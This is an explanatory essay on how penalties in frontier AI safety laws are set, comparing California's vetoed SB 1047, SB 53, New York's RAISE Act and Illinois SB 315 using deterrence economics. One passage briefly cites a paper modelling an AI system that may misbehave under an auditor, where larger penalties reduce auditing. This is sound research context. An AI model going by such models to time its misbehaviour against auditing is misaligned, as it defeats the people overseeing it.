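# Penalties for breaking frontier AI safety laws: how they are set, whether they deter, and what they discourage

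## What the penalties punish, and how a penalty deters

Frontier AI safety laws require the developers of the most capable AI models to plan for severe risks and to keep the public and the authorities informed about them. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have such laws, and all four back these duties with fines. How large a fine must be to change a company's behavior depends largely on how often violations are detected and how much the company gains from them. If a fine is too large or too unpredictable, developers may give up research and products that lawmakers did not mean to forbid.

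The US state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Their main duties fall on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU's AI Act sets duties for a wider category, general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. It adds further duties for the most capable of these, which it treats as posing systemic risk.

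The case for penalties predates the laws. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) thought that voluntary certification would probably not secure compliance with safety standards. *Frontier AI Regulation*, their white paper, whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, suggested that governments either empower an authority to find and sanction violations or require a licence to deploy frontier models and perhaps to develop them. It also described regulation as difficult to balance, since it could stifle innovation or move too slowly for the technology.

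A developer can break these laws by not publishing a safety framework (its plan for assessing and reducing severe risks), or by publishing one and not following it. It can also release a model without the required assessment or testing, fail to report a critical safety incident (an event serious enough that the law requires a report), or answer a regulator's questions untruthfully. None of these violations requires that anyone was hurt, and a skipped test may have no victim yet. This is one reason the state enforces these laws. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) point out in their survey *law, public enforcement of* that private lawsuits work well when victims know who injured them, and that public investigation has to take over when they do not.

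The usual sanction is a civil penalty, which the developer pays to the state without a criminal conviction. Each law sets a ceiling, from $1 million to $3 million in the US states and up to 3% of worldwide turnover in the EU. A court order makes the developer do what it failed to do, or stop what it is doing, but takes no money for past violations. Disgorgement takes away the profit from the violation. Market withdrawal removes the model from sale. Damages go to the people whom the violation injured and depend on the size of the injury, whereas the legislature can base a fine on any measure it chooses.

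### The deterrence condition

Gary Becker gave the modern economic account of punishment in a 1968 article, *Crime and Punishment* (reprinted as Becker, 1974). It assumes that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain and lose. The assumption is doubtful for an impulsive offence such as a bar fight, but it fits better for a company that uses legal advice and financial estimates to decide on a release date.

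What the company weighs is the expected penalty, the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives the simplest case: a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction deters, to a first approximation, like a certain loss of $100. Exposure also costs a company customers, staff and goodwill. Becker has no separate term for that loss, but Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, include one in an illustrative model of compliance with India's data protection law. With it, a developer complies when

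G < p(F + L),

where G is its gain from the violation, p the probability that the authorities detect and punish it, F the penalty and L the loss of reputation that comes with exposure.

Consider an imaginary developer with $20 billion in annual revenue that has just finished a $1 billion training run. By skipping some of the required tests it can release the new model early and gain $60 million. Suppose that p is 0.3 and set reputation aside. The penalty must then exceed $60 million divided by 0.3, which is $200 million. That is a fifth of the cost of the training run, or less than four days' revenue. The figure moves a good deal with the detection probability, and a loss of reputation worth $50 million takes the same amount off each threshold:

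| Detection probability | Penalty needed, no reputational loss | Penalty needed, $50 million reputational loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | $600 million | $550 million |
| 0.3 | $200 million | $150 million |
| 0.6 | $100 million | $50 million |
| 0.9 | $67 million | $17 million |

The condition also shows why disgorgement alone is weak. If the authorities take back the $60 million in three cases out of ten, the developer still comes out $42 million ahead on average. Withdrawal is a much heavier threat. A month off the market would cost the developer almost $1.7 billion in revenue if all its sales depended on the model. Withdrawal also keeps a dangerous product away from the public, whether or not the threat deterred anyone. Polinsky and Shavell note in their survey that the right severity for sanctions used this way depends only on the harm that removal prevents, not on the odds of detection.

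Two things complicate the use of the formula. First, deterrence depends on the p the developer believes in, and new laws offer little enforcement history on which to base that belief. Second, individuals within the company make the decisions. Polinsky and Shavell answer that a firm facing the right expected fine has reason to monitor its employees and write their contracts accordingly. They argue that the law should generally fine the firm, since fining employees who cannot pay in full would let both the employees and the firm escape part of the penalty. But they allow that where an employee has too little money for contractual penalties to deter misconduct, the threat of prison may control it when a fine on the employer does not.

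### Harm or gain as the yardstick

A legislature can use the condition to work out how large a penalty must be to stop a violation, but not to decide whether the law should try to stop every violation. Economists have two conflicting rules for that decision.

The harm-based rule, which goes back to Jeremy Bentham, sets F = h/p, where h is the harm the violation causes. The expected penalty then equals the harm, so a company breaks the law only if it gains more than others lose. (If imposing the fine costs the state k, Polinsky and Shavell add k to the fine, because the violator caused that expense too.) The gain-based rule sets F above G/p, which deters the violation regardless of how much harm it causes.

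Suppose the early release has an expected harm of $30 million. The harm-based penalty is then $100 million, the expected penalty is $30 million, and the developer goes ahead because it still expects to profit by $30 million. By the logic of the rule this is a success, because the developer's $60 million gain exceeds the $30 million loss to everyone else. The reasoning holds if the $60 million reflects new value, for instance because hospitals got a useful tool two months sooner and paid for it.

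Much of the reward for an early release may come from competitors' lost sales, though. Suppose the $60 million comes entirely from customers who would otherwise have bought a comparable model from a competitor. The competitor loses about as much as the developer gains, so the release causes $30 million of harm with no offsetting benefit, and the harm-based penalty fails to prevent it. The same problem arises whenever more than half the gain comes from rivals, because the new value is then less than the $30 million of harm, yet a $100 million penalty still doesn't deter the release. One fix is to count the rivals' losses as harm. If the whole gain comes from them, h becomes $90 million and the penalty $300 million, which is enough to deter the release. The other fix is to use the gain-based rule.

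Stigler had a broader objection to giving the violator's gain any weight. He asked what evidence there was that society values the satisfaction a murderer or an arsonist gets, and concluded that such gains were too rare and capricious to limit punishment. Skipping a safety test is far less serious than arson, and early access to a good model has value. But a legislature that makes a test compulsory has arguably already decided that the value of skipping it should not count, at least in the ordinary case. Anyone who accepts that should prefer the gain-based rule for these duties.

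The strongest argument for basing liability on harm rather than gain is that courts can misjudge both amounts (Polinsky and Shavell 1993, *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*). If an act earns someone $1,000 and the court estimates the gain at $950, gain-based liability leaves them a $50 profit, so they go ahead whether the harm is $2,000 or $200,000. Under harm-based liability, the act would be profitable only if the court put the $200,000 harm below $1,000. Polinsky and Shavell calculate the effect of such errors for a hypothetical population of a million people whose gains and harms are each spread evenly from $1 to $100. Errors of at most a dollar in both measurements lower social welfare by 32% under gain-based liability and by less than 1% under harm-based liability. If the possible error in harm grows to $25, the losses are 35% and 4%.

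The imaginary developer could profit in the same way. If the regulator estimates its gain at $50 million when the actual gain is $60 million, the penalty is $167 million, the expected penalty is $50 million, and the developer's expected profit from the violation is $10 million.

It is less clear how far this result applies to frontier AI. When companies can anticipate the errors, Polinsky and Shavell's ranking holds only if the possible error in measuring harm is small enough. (When companies cannot anticipate them, harm-based liability is better even without that condition.) Expected harm of $30 million might represent a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $30 billion disaster. If the true chance is one in ten thousand, the harm-based penalty falls to $10 million, and if it is one in a hundred, the penalty rises to $1 billion. Few people would claim to know which of the three chances is right.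 The profit from releasing eight weeks early is far easier to estimate, because the company's forecasts and sales records provide evidence of it. As a compromise, Polinsky and Shavell suggest charging the estimated gain plus a margin large enough to cover an underestimate. If the regulator in the example adds half to its $50 million estimate, the penalty becomes $250 million and the violation is no longer profitable. For duties such as testing and reporting, where the harm is speculative and the gain can be estimated from records, it seems to me a mistake to insist on measuring harm.

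### Error, vague rules and lawful work

Regulators also sometimes punish a developer that did nothing wrong. If q is the probability that this happens to a compliant developer, lawful work carries an expected cost of qF, and the developer drops any project worth less to it than that. With q at 0.02 and F at $200 million, the threshold is $4 million. The company would drop a safety study or a small research release that would bring it $3 million, even if the work were worth many times that to outside researchers, because it counts only its own share of the benefit. Economists call this problem over-deterrence, and the loss of research, publication or deployment through fear of penalties is its chilling effect.

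Wrongful penalties also weaken deterrence, because a company compares what it expects to pay if it violates the law with what it expects to pay if it complies, and errors narrow the difference. In the notation of Polinsky and Shavell's survey, let εA be the chance that a detected violator escapes the penalty and εC the chance that an investigated innocent company is penalized. Violating is profitable when the gain exceeds (1 − εA − εC)pF. In the example, if violators pay with probability 0.3 and compliant developers with probability 0.02, the difference is 0.28, and the penalty needed to deter rises from $200 million to about $214 million. The larger penalty also discourages slightly more lawful work.

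A regulator cannot lower the $4 million threshold for abandoned work simply by investigating more often. If it doubles its investigations at the same error rate, it can halve the fine, but it also doubles the number of wrongful penalties, so the threshold stays the same. Making fewer errors per investigation would lower it. Agencies may underinvest in this accuracy because, as Stigler observed, they do not bear, and so do not fully count, the costs they impose on the firms they regulate.

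Honest error is most likely where the rule is vague, and several of the duties in these laws have unclear limits. Records can show whether a developer published its framework by a given date, but the adequacy of its testing is a matter of degree. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985; a working paper published as an article in 1986) models a company that must choose how much care to take before it learns where a court will draw the line. The company may escape liability even if it falls short, so it is tempted to take too little care. But any extra care also lowers its chance of paying the penalty, so it may take too much.

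Whether a developer tests too much or too little depends on how quickly testing lowers its risk of a penalty. Suppose that testing costs $5 million a week, that any finding of inadequacy costs the developer $200 million, and that at the socially ideal amount of testing, the last week prevents just $5 million of expected harm. If one more week would cut the chance of such a finding from 10% to 6%, it would save the developer $8 million in expected penalties, so the developer would keep testing past the ideal amount. If a week near that point would cut the chance only from 10% to 9%, it would save $2 million, and the developer would stop too soon.

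Calfee and Craswell show that the right flat fine is the additional harm divided by the additional probability of punishment, both measured at the ideal level of care. That is $125 million in the first case and $500 million in the second. The familiar formula of harm divided by probability gives the correct flat fine only when the company faces a yes-or-no choice. It also works as a multiplier when the penalty starts at zero for a trivial shortfall and grows with the excess harm. If the law instead charges the full harm as soon as a company crosses the line, the multiplier should be smaller and may need to be below one. Craswell (1999) compared several ways of setting penalties in *Deterrence and Damages* and again found that the formula often misses the optimum.

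In AI laws, a penalty that suits a missed publication deadline may therefore be a poor fit for inadequate testing. A steep fine for any shortfall from a vague standard encourages much more excessive caution than a fine that grows with the shortfall.

Companies seem to dislike vague rules as much as fines. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, by Baker and Raskolnikov, explains why large, well-advised corporations will accept less favourable rules if the rules are clear. When uncertainty rises, a company loses directly from the greater chance that a regulator will disapprove of its conduct, and it can recover little of that loss by adjusting its behaviour. Their 2017 summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog adds that uncertainty harms firms when enforcement is targeted, so that larger departures from the rule are more likely to draw a response. Clearer rules may also help the regulator.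 *Probabilistic Compliance*, a law-review article, concludes that with less uncertainty, companies tend to take more compliant positions and are also better off.

### Harm larger than the firm can pay

Raising a penalty above what a company can pay does not make it a stronger deterrent. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) discusses it as one of the limits of liability law. The problem matters for AI because the possible harms are so large. Suppose the law penalized the imaginary developer only if the one-in-a-thousand, $30 billion disaster happened. A penalty equal to the harm would be $30 billion, one and a half times the developer's annual revenue. If the company could raise at most $20 billion before it failed, its expected payment would be a thousandth of that, or $20 million, even if detection were certain. That is less than the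 $60 million it would gain by skipping the tests, and a larger statutory penalty would not change this because the company could not pay it.

Punishing the skipped test avoids much of this. Polinsky and Shavell compare a fine for storing chemicals in a substandard tank with a fine for the spill when the tank ruptures. Both can deter equally well in principle, but the fine for the tank can be smaller, because expected harm is smaller than actual harm, so the firm is more likely to be able to pay it. For the developer, the fine would be $200 million for the omission, compared with tens of billions for the catastrophe. But someone has to judge how dangerous the omission was before anything has gone wrong, whereas the harm from a spill can be measured.

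Fines of any size are also the wrong tool for preventing harm that a company did not choose. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) observes that regulation assumes firms can foresee and control the conduct for which it holds them responsible. AI systems that choose their own means to a goal weaken both assumptions, and knowledge of the risks is spread across the companies that build, adapt and use a model. The paper's cases are mostly businesses that use AI, such as banks and online platforms. A frontier developer can control whether it files a report or runs a test, so the objection applies more strongly to penalties for what a model does after release.

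### Worse violations must cost more

Once a company has decided to break a rule, the schedule of penalties affects how serious the violation is. Stigler gave the example of a thief who will lose a hand for taking five dollars and so might as well take five thousand. A heavier penalty for the larger theft would give the thief a reason not to commit it, an effect economists call marginal deterrence.

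A frontier AI developer that breaks a safety law has an obvious reason to conceal the violation. Suppose the developer has skipped its tests, and lying to the regulator about them would lower the probability of detection from 0.3 to 0.1. If the penalty is $200 million either way, lying reduces the expected penalty by $40 million, from $60 million to $20 million. To remove this incentive, the combined penalty for skipping the tests and lying about them must exceed $600 million, three times the penalty for skipping them alone. Reducing the penalty for developers that report their own violations also weakens the incentive to lie.

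A single maximum penalty for every violation therefore causes problems if courts routinely impose it. But Polinsky and Shavell warn that keeping penalties for worse violations sufficiently higher may mean setting those for lesser violations so low that they deter nobody, particularly where the law sets a maximum. To avoid this, they suggest putting more effort into detecting the worse violations. For AI laws, that would mean checking whether developers' statements are true more thoroughly than whether their filings are on time.

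### Detection against severity

In the simplest version of the theory, a regulator can offset a lower chance of detection with a higher penalty. A 30% chance of a $200 million penalty and a 60% chance of a $100 million penalty both cost the violator $60 million on average. Since investigators cost money and raising a fine costs almost nothing, Becker's argument leads to very high fines and very little detection. He thought this explained the harsh punishments and low odds of conviction in eighteenth- and nineteenth-century England, which faced steady political pressure to save on policing. A legislature with a small AI office faces a similar temptation to raise fines instead of funding more investigators.

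Very high fines run into the limits of what firms can pay, narrow the gap in punishment between minor and serious violations, and make each wrongful penalty more frightening. When exposure also damages a firm's reputation, doubling the probability of detection raises the expected cost of a violation more than doubling the fine does. If the fine and the reputational loss are each $100 million and the probability of detection is 0.3, the expected cost is $60 million. Doubling the fine raises it to $90 million, while doubling the probability raises it to $120 million. Darapaneni and colleagues likewise conclude from their model that detection matters more than the size of the fine. Becker reported that offenders respond more to the odds of conviction than to the sentence, but the data covered felonies such as robbery and burglary and are weak evidence about large companies.

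The reasoning so far treats the probability of detection as fixed, but game-theoretic models let the inspector choose how hard to look. Their players and payoffs are invented, so they are not evidence of what AI developers have done. One well-known result, the "paradox of penalties", is that a larger fine can reduce auditing without reducing violations. Suppose that an audit costs the regulator $2 million and that it values catching a violation at $20 million. Auditing is then worthwhile only if more than a tenth of developers are violating. Developers violate only if the chance of an audit is below $60 million divided by the fine. At a fine of $200 million, the two sides settle where a tenth of developers violate and the regulator audits 30% of all developers. If the fine doubles, the regulator needs to audit only 15% to hold developers in check, so it cuts back to that level and the violation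 rate stays at a tenth. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds the same pattern in a game between an AI system that solves tasks and an auditor that checks it. A larger penalty reduces auditing, and the rate of good behaviour depends only on the auditor's payoffs. Researchers have disputed how well the paradox holds when the game repeats or has many players. It also depends on the regulator being free to audit less, so it would not arise under a law that fixed the frequency of audits.

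*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models AI companies racing to bring a new capability to market, overseen by private regulators whom the government licenses and pays. A company that neglects safety moves faster but risks a disaster. A regulator can invest in good evaluation tools or save the money and detect nothing. If it catches an unsafe company, it slows that company's development, so the sanction is lost time in the race rather than a fine. Companies see how much the regulator has invested before they decide how to behave, and they switch to safe development where the tools are good enough.

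How regulators are paid matters a great deal. Paying them a bounty for each unsafe company they catch works badly, because good regulators deter the conduct that would earn them the bounty and so lose the reason to invest. Paying them always, except when they miss something they should have found, works better. In the model, effective regulators can also deter too much. When the risk of disaster is low and skipping precautions gives a large speed advantage, they slow down companies that society would prefer to see move fast, and governments are unlikely to know in advance whether they are in that situation.

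Better detection also requires rules whose violation a test can reliably detect. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) works out mathematically when a rule can keep every non-compliant provider out of a market without shutting out compliant ones, given that the regulator sees only a finite sample of a system's behaviour. Some attractive requirements fail this test; for example, a provider can game a rule about a system's accuracy for its worst-served group of users by randomizing. The regulator can respond with a more conservative rule, but that rule turns away some systems that meet the original standard. The result assumes that providers calculate rationally and act alone, and the paper notes that real ones may be cautious or may coordinate.

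## California's vetoed SB 1047: a penalty tied to the cost of training

In 2024 the California legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have fined developers of the largest AI models a percentage of the cost of the computing power used to train them. Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The bill shows how a fine can grow with the size of the model. Its opponents argued in detail that penalties would discourage AI research and the release of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter.

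### What the attorney general could seek

The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered fine-tuned versions of these models (versions trained further on new data) if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Before training began, the developer had to write a safety and security protocol and be able to shut the model down. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It also had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

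AGORA's database of AI policy documents reproduces the final text in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). A developer could be fined for breaking one of these duties only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for any later one. A developer that skipped its assessment would have owed no fine if this caused none of these harms and posed no imminent threat. The bill did not define "imminent". The harm did not have to be a critical one, so a single injury could have been enough.

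The bill based the cost on the average market price of cloud computing at the time of training, regardless of what the developer had paid, so a company with its own data centers would have faced the same ceiling as one that rented the same computing power. The ceilings would have been $10 million and $30 million for a $100 million training run, about the smallest the bill covered, and $100 million and $300 million for a $1 billion run.

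The attorney general could also have sought injunctions, damages, punitive damages, legal costs and any other relief the court thought appropriate. Only the fine required harm or imminent risk, so a court could have ordered a developer to write a missing protocol before any harm occurred. After a disaster, damages could have far exceeded the fine. Damages for a $500 million cyberattack would have been five times the maximum first-violation fine on a $1 billion training run. The bill would have voided contracts that shifted liability to customers and directed courts to disregard corporate structures that a developer had set up to avoid paying. Fines for auditors and operators of computing clusters had much lower, fixed limits of $50,000 for a first violation and $10 million in total for related violations.

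### Computing cost as the base for a fine

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March draft, describes the percentages without explaining why the bill based them on cost. But the choice has practical advantages. Training cost grows with the model, so a percentage keeps pace with larger models, unlike a fixed dollar ceiling. The cost is also known before the model earns anything, whereas a fine based on revenue would be close to zero for a start-up that had not launched a product. For a conglomerate, someone would also have to decide which revenue to count. Under SB 1047, developers would have had to estimate the market price of their training runs anyway, to find out whether the bill applied. And a company that can afford a training run can usually afford a tenth of its cost, so the fine would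 have been less likely than most large penalties to exceed what the violator could pay.

If C is the computing cost and p the chance of being punished, the expected fine for a first violation was at most 0.1pC. With p at 0.3, that is 3% of the computing cost, and the maximum for later violations is 9%. Suppose the imaginary developer from earlier has just finished a $1 billion training run, with all of the money spent on computing, and can gain $60 million by skipping some tests. That gain is 6% of the computing cost, so the fine would not deter a first violation but would deter a second.

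That calculation favors the bill because it assumes that the state could punish the company just for skipping the tests. If skipping them had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to a disaster, and nobody could show an imminent threat before then, the expected fine for a first violation would be at most $100,000. Damages would add to that, but the company would have at most $20 billion to pay them, so its total expected loss would still be no more than $20 million, a third of its gain.

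Basing the fine on computing cost would also be a weakness even if the fine applied to every violation, because that cost measures neither the gain from a violation nor the harm it causes. Suppose two developers each gain $20 million by skipping the same test, one on a model with computing costs of $1 billion and the other on a model with computing costs of $150 million. The first could be fined up to $100 million and the second only up to $15 million. The cheaper model might even be more dangerous, if its developer had trained it on more hazardous material or given it weaker safeguards.

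Falling computing prices would also have reduced the fine. If prices halved, a new model trained exactly like the $1 billion one would cost $500 million, and the first-violation ceiling would drop to $50 million. If prices fell by nine tenths, the model would no longer cost more than $100 million, and the bill would not cover it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), an analysis of the June draft, acknowledged this problem. A state body could update the computing threshold from 2027 but could not change the $100 million test, so the legislature might have had to lower it. Developers have tended to spend their savings on larger training runs, which would have raised the ceiling again for the largest models.

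The penalty calculation might also have left out much of what a developer spends on a model. It was based on the cost of the computing power used to train the covered model, which excludes the cost of running the model for customers. That matters for models that reason at length before they answer, because part of their ability comes from computing power used while they run. It is less clear whether further training after release would have counted. The developer could have argued that this training produced a "derivative" of the model, which the bill defined separately, and added nothing to the cost of training the original.

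### How the penalties changed between drafts

The percentages stayed at 10% and 30% throughout, but almost everything around them changed between the June draft and the final text:

| | March and June drafts | Final text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base of the fine | Cost of developing the model, excluding labor | Cost of the computing power used in training |
| Harm or imminent risk needed for a fine | No | Yes |
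| Harm or imminent risk needed for court orders and damages | Yes | No |
| Deletion of the model | Named as a remedy | Not named |
| False certification to the state | Perjury, a crime | Civil liability only |

The narrower base made the fine smaller, and also easier to calculate because the state no longer had to examine what a developer had spent on data or equipment.

The risk of criminal prosecution came from a certification that developers made under penalty of perjury. Under the March draft, a developer that wanted to avoid most of the duties had to certify that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the draft of June 5, asked only for "reasonable assurance" and specified that this did not mean full certainty, but it kept the penalty of perjury. Later that month the Assembly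 committee removed the exemption that required this certification. Developers still had to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that they were complying with the bill.

Wiener removed the criminal penalties in August. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reports that the amendments also dropped the proposed new regulator, required "reasonable care" instead of reasonable assurance, and restricted what the attorney general could do before any harm occurred. ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle to try and ‘water down’* reports that Wiener said the amendments included several, but not all, of the changes the AI developer Anthropic had proposed.

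Perjury requires a knowingly false statement, so an honest mistake about a model's abilities would not have been a crime under the earlier drafts. Even so, a chief technology officer might hesitate to sign a statement about a technology that nobody fully understands if a prosecutor could later question their honesty. Removing the threat of perjury charges made it easier for honest officers to sign but also made lying less risky for the individuals who decide what the company tells the state.

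The new condition on fines probably mattered more. It protected developers from large fines for falling slightly short of a vague standard when nobody was hurt, but it also gave up much of the advantage of punishing a skipped test directly. For ordinary violations, the state would have had to rely on injunctions, which make a developer comply late but don't penalize it for the delay.

### The case that the bill would chill research

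Opponents argued that developers could not tell what the bill required. In its account of a letter to legislators, the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the March draft required reports of "unsafe" behavior without defining the word, "leaving developers to guess if they must report an incident" (CalChamber, 2024). It also called the certainty required for certification "impracticable if not impossible to obtain". A coalition of industry associations read the bill as requiring developers to certify that a model was safe before training it, and objected that a model cannot be tested until it is trained.

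The Senate committee rejected the catch-22 argument because a developer that could not certify its model could still train it after putting safeguards in place. But the committee largely agreed with critics about the bill's vagueness, calling the language "arguably overly vague". Wiener had deliberately left parts of it open because the relevant standards were still developing. The final text listed four considerations for judging reasonable care, including how a developer's protocol compared with its competitors', but none was conclusive, so developers would still have had to guess what a court would consider reasonable.

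The argument about altered copies was the most serious for open-weight developers, who cannot monitor what people do with a model's weights or take them back after publishing them. CalChamber thought liability should fall on the user who intended harm, not on a developer who could not foresee every use. The Assembly committee supported the bill but shared some of this concern. Under the June draft, the original developer remained responsible for an altered copy until someone had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 operations, almost a third of the computation needed to train the smallest covered model. OpenAI had reported that a model's behavior starts to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (fragments of words). Leaked figures, which the committee warned might be unreliable, put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. The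 committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety against so much possible alteration.

Later changes to the bill addressed part of this objection. The shutdown duty came to cover only copies under the developer's control, and anyone who spent more than $10 million on substantial fine-tuning could become the responsible developer. Read literally, the final definition of a derivative even excluded copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million. But the original developer still had to test for the risks of later modification and take reasonable care that the original model did not "materially enable" a critical harm. The bill didn't settle whether it would be reasonable to publish weights whose safeguards a stranger could remove cheaply, so a cautious legal department might well have advised against publishing them.

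Opponents also worried about the bill's effect on small laboratories. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, told the Senate committee that the bill would lead to fewer new models and entrench the largest companies. Wiener replied that it applied only to a "very small handful" of developers and that the vast majority of AI start-ups would have "zero new duties". The bill had no dollar threshold in March, and Wiener was citing what such models cost at the time. The June draft added the $100 million threshold. No existing model had reached it by late August, according to ABC News' *California advances landmark legislation to regulate large AI models*.

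The threshold is a good reason to doubt that small laboratories would have had to pay for compliance or fines, but a weaker reason to doubt that they would have lost access to other companies' models. A start-up building on a large company's open-weight model would have had no duties of its own, but it would have suffered if that company had stopped publishing weights.

Wiener also maintained that the bill asked for little new. A statement from his office said that it "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made". If so, careful developers had little to fear from it, although a voluntary promise is easier to live with than one that a court can enforce. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, wanted the commitments to be enforceable and told the Senate committee that the state needed "legislation with real teeth".

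Few of these objections were about the penalties themselves. CalChamber criticized those separately as "excessively harsh", citing possible criminal liability, deletion of the model, and fines that could amount to "many millions". By August, Wiener had removed the criminal liability, and the final text no longer mentioned deletion. The fines remained, but they were not large for the biggest companies. A $100 million fine is less than two days' revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion a year. If a compliant developer had a 2% chance of being fined that amount by mistake, the expected cost would be $2 million, and the bill's requirement of harm or imminent risk would have made such mistakes rarer.

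Fortune (2024) reported opponents' fear that "burdensome technical requirements and potential fines" would stifle innovation, and OpenAI's claim that companies would leave California. The requirements seem a more likely source of any chilling effect than the fines. Even without fines, a developer of open-weight models would have had to worry about what counted as reasonable care and about damages with no fixed limit. The bill never took effect, so the predictions remain untested. The measured evidence on chilling effects comes from other laws, mainly European data protection law.

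### The veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's scope and did not list the penalties among his reasons. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions, used sensitive data or operated in a high-risk setting, and so would apply strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. He wanted regulation to be based on empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

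On enforcement he sided with the bill's supporters, writing that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". He linked the risk of curtailing innovation to the bill's focus on large models, not to its fines. But his main objection also applies to the penalty formula, because if training cost is a poor guide to which models are dangerous, it is also a poor basis for setting fines.

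Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law by Wiener that caps penalties at $1 million per violation. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the penalties tied to computing cost among the most controversial provisions that the new law left out. For a first violation involving a $1 billion training run, the cap is a hundredth of what SB 1047 would have allowed.

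## California, New York and Illinois: ceilings of $1 million to $3 million

Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 lets California fine a developer for a violation that caused no harm and posed no imminent threat. New York has since passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois has passed SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Both laws follow SB 53 closely. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the other two take effect on January 1, 2027, although Illinois doesn't require safety frameworks or audits until a year later.

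### What the attorneys general can fine

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the official name of SB 53, allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A large frontier developer is liable if it fails to publish a required document or send it to the state, fails to report a critical safety incident, or breaks its own safety framework. It is also liable for a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework. ("Catastrophic risk" means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage.)

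The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both cap penalties at $3 million for each violation after the first. They punish the same conduct, except that Illinois also penalizes a developer that doesn't hire an auditor.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
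| Ceiling for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Ceiling for each later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Missing or false disclosure statement | No such duty | $1,000 a day | $1,000 a day |
| Who enforces the main penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Who imposes the daily fine | – | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency |
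| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual audit | No | No | From 2028 |

None of the three laws requires any particular safety test. A developer that skips a test breaks the law only if its framework promised that test or if it misleads people about what it did.

The laws list only one factor for setting the main penalties, the severity of the violation. They don't mention the developer's revenue, its gain from the violation, or whether it reported the violation itself. A judge might treat some of these as part of severity, but a developer deciding whether to report a violation can't count on a smaller penalty for doing so.

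Companies that train frontier models but earn $500 million or less must also publish a short report with each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the main penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers, so a start-up has little reason to abandon a project for fear of these fines.

The laws don't define "violation", so the maximum penalty depends on how courts count. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to carry out ten assessments before a release and carries out none. A California court could count this as one violation, with a ceiling of $1 million, or as ten, with a combined ceiling of $10 million. In New York and Illinois, courts would also have to decide whether the higher ceiling for "subsequent" violations applies to every violation after the first or only to those committed after a court has penalized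 the developer for an earlier one. The maximum for ten violations would be $28 million on the first reading and $10 million on the second.

A state would probably find it harder to count each day of delay as a new violation. New York and Illinois set a daily fine only for the disclosure statement, a filing that identifies the developer, its owners and its contacts. A court could infer that they did not intend one for the other duties.

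The same omission can break more than one state's law, and nothing in the three laws prevents each state from fining the developer. Once Illinois's framework duty begins in 2028, a developer that breaks one promise for the first time could owe $3 million across the three states.

### How $10 million became $1 million

An earlier version of SB 53 capped penalties at $10 million. A California State Assembly committee analysis from September 2025 lists the cut to $1 million among several amendments that softened the bill. Other amendments narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that caused actual harm and protected statements made in good faith. An Assembly analysis from July had described an audit duty that would start in 2030, to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow, but the final law has no such duty.

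New York also cut its ceilings by 90%. Before the legislature replaced its text, RAISE allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the reduction as part of a wider move toward California's law. The same amendment adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and delayed enforcement until January 2027.

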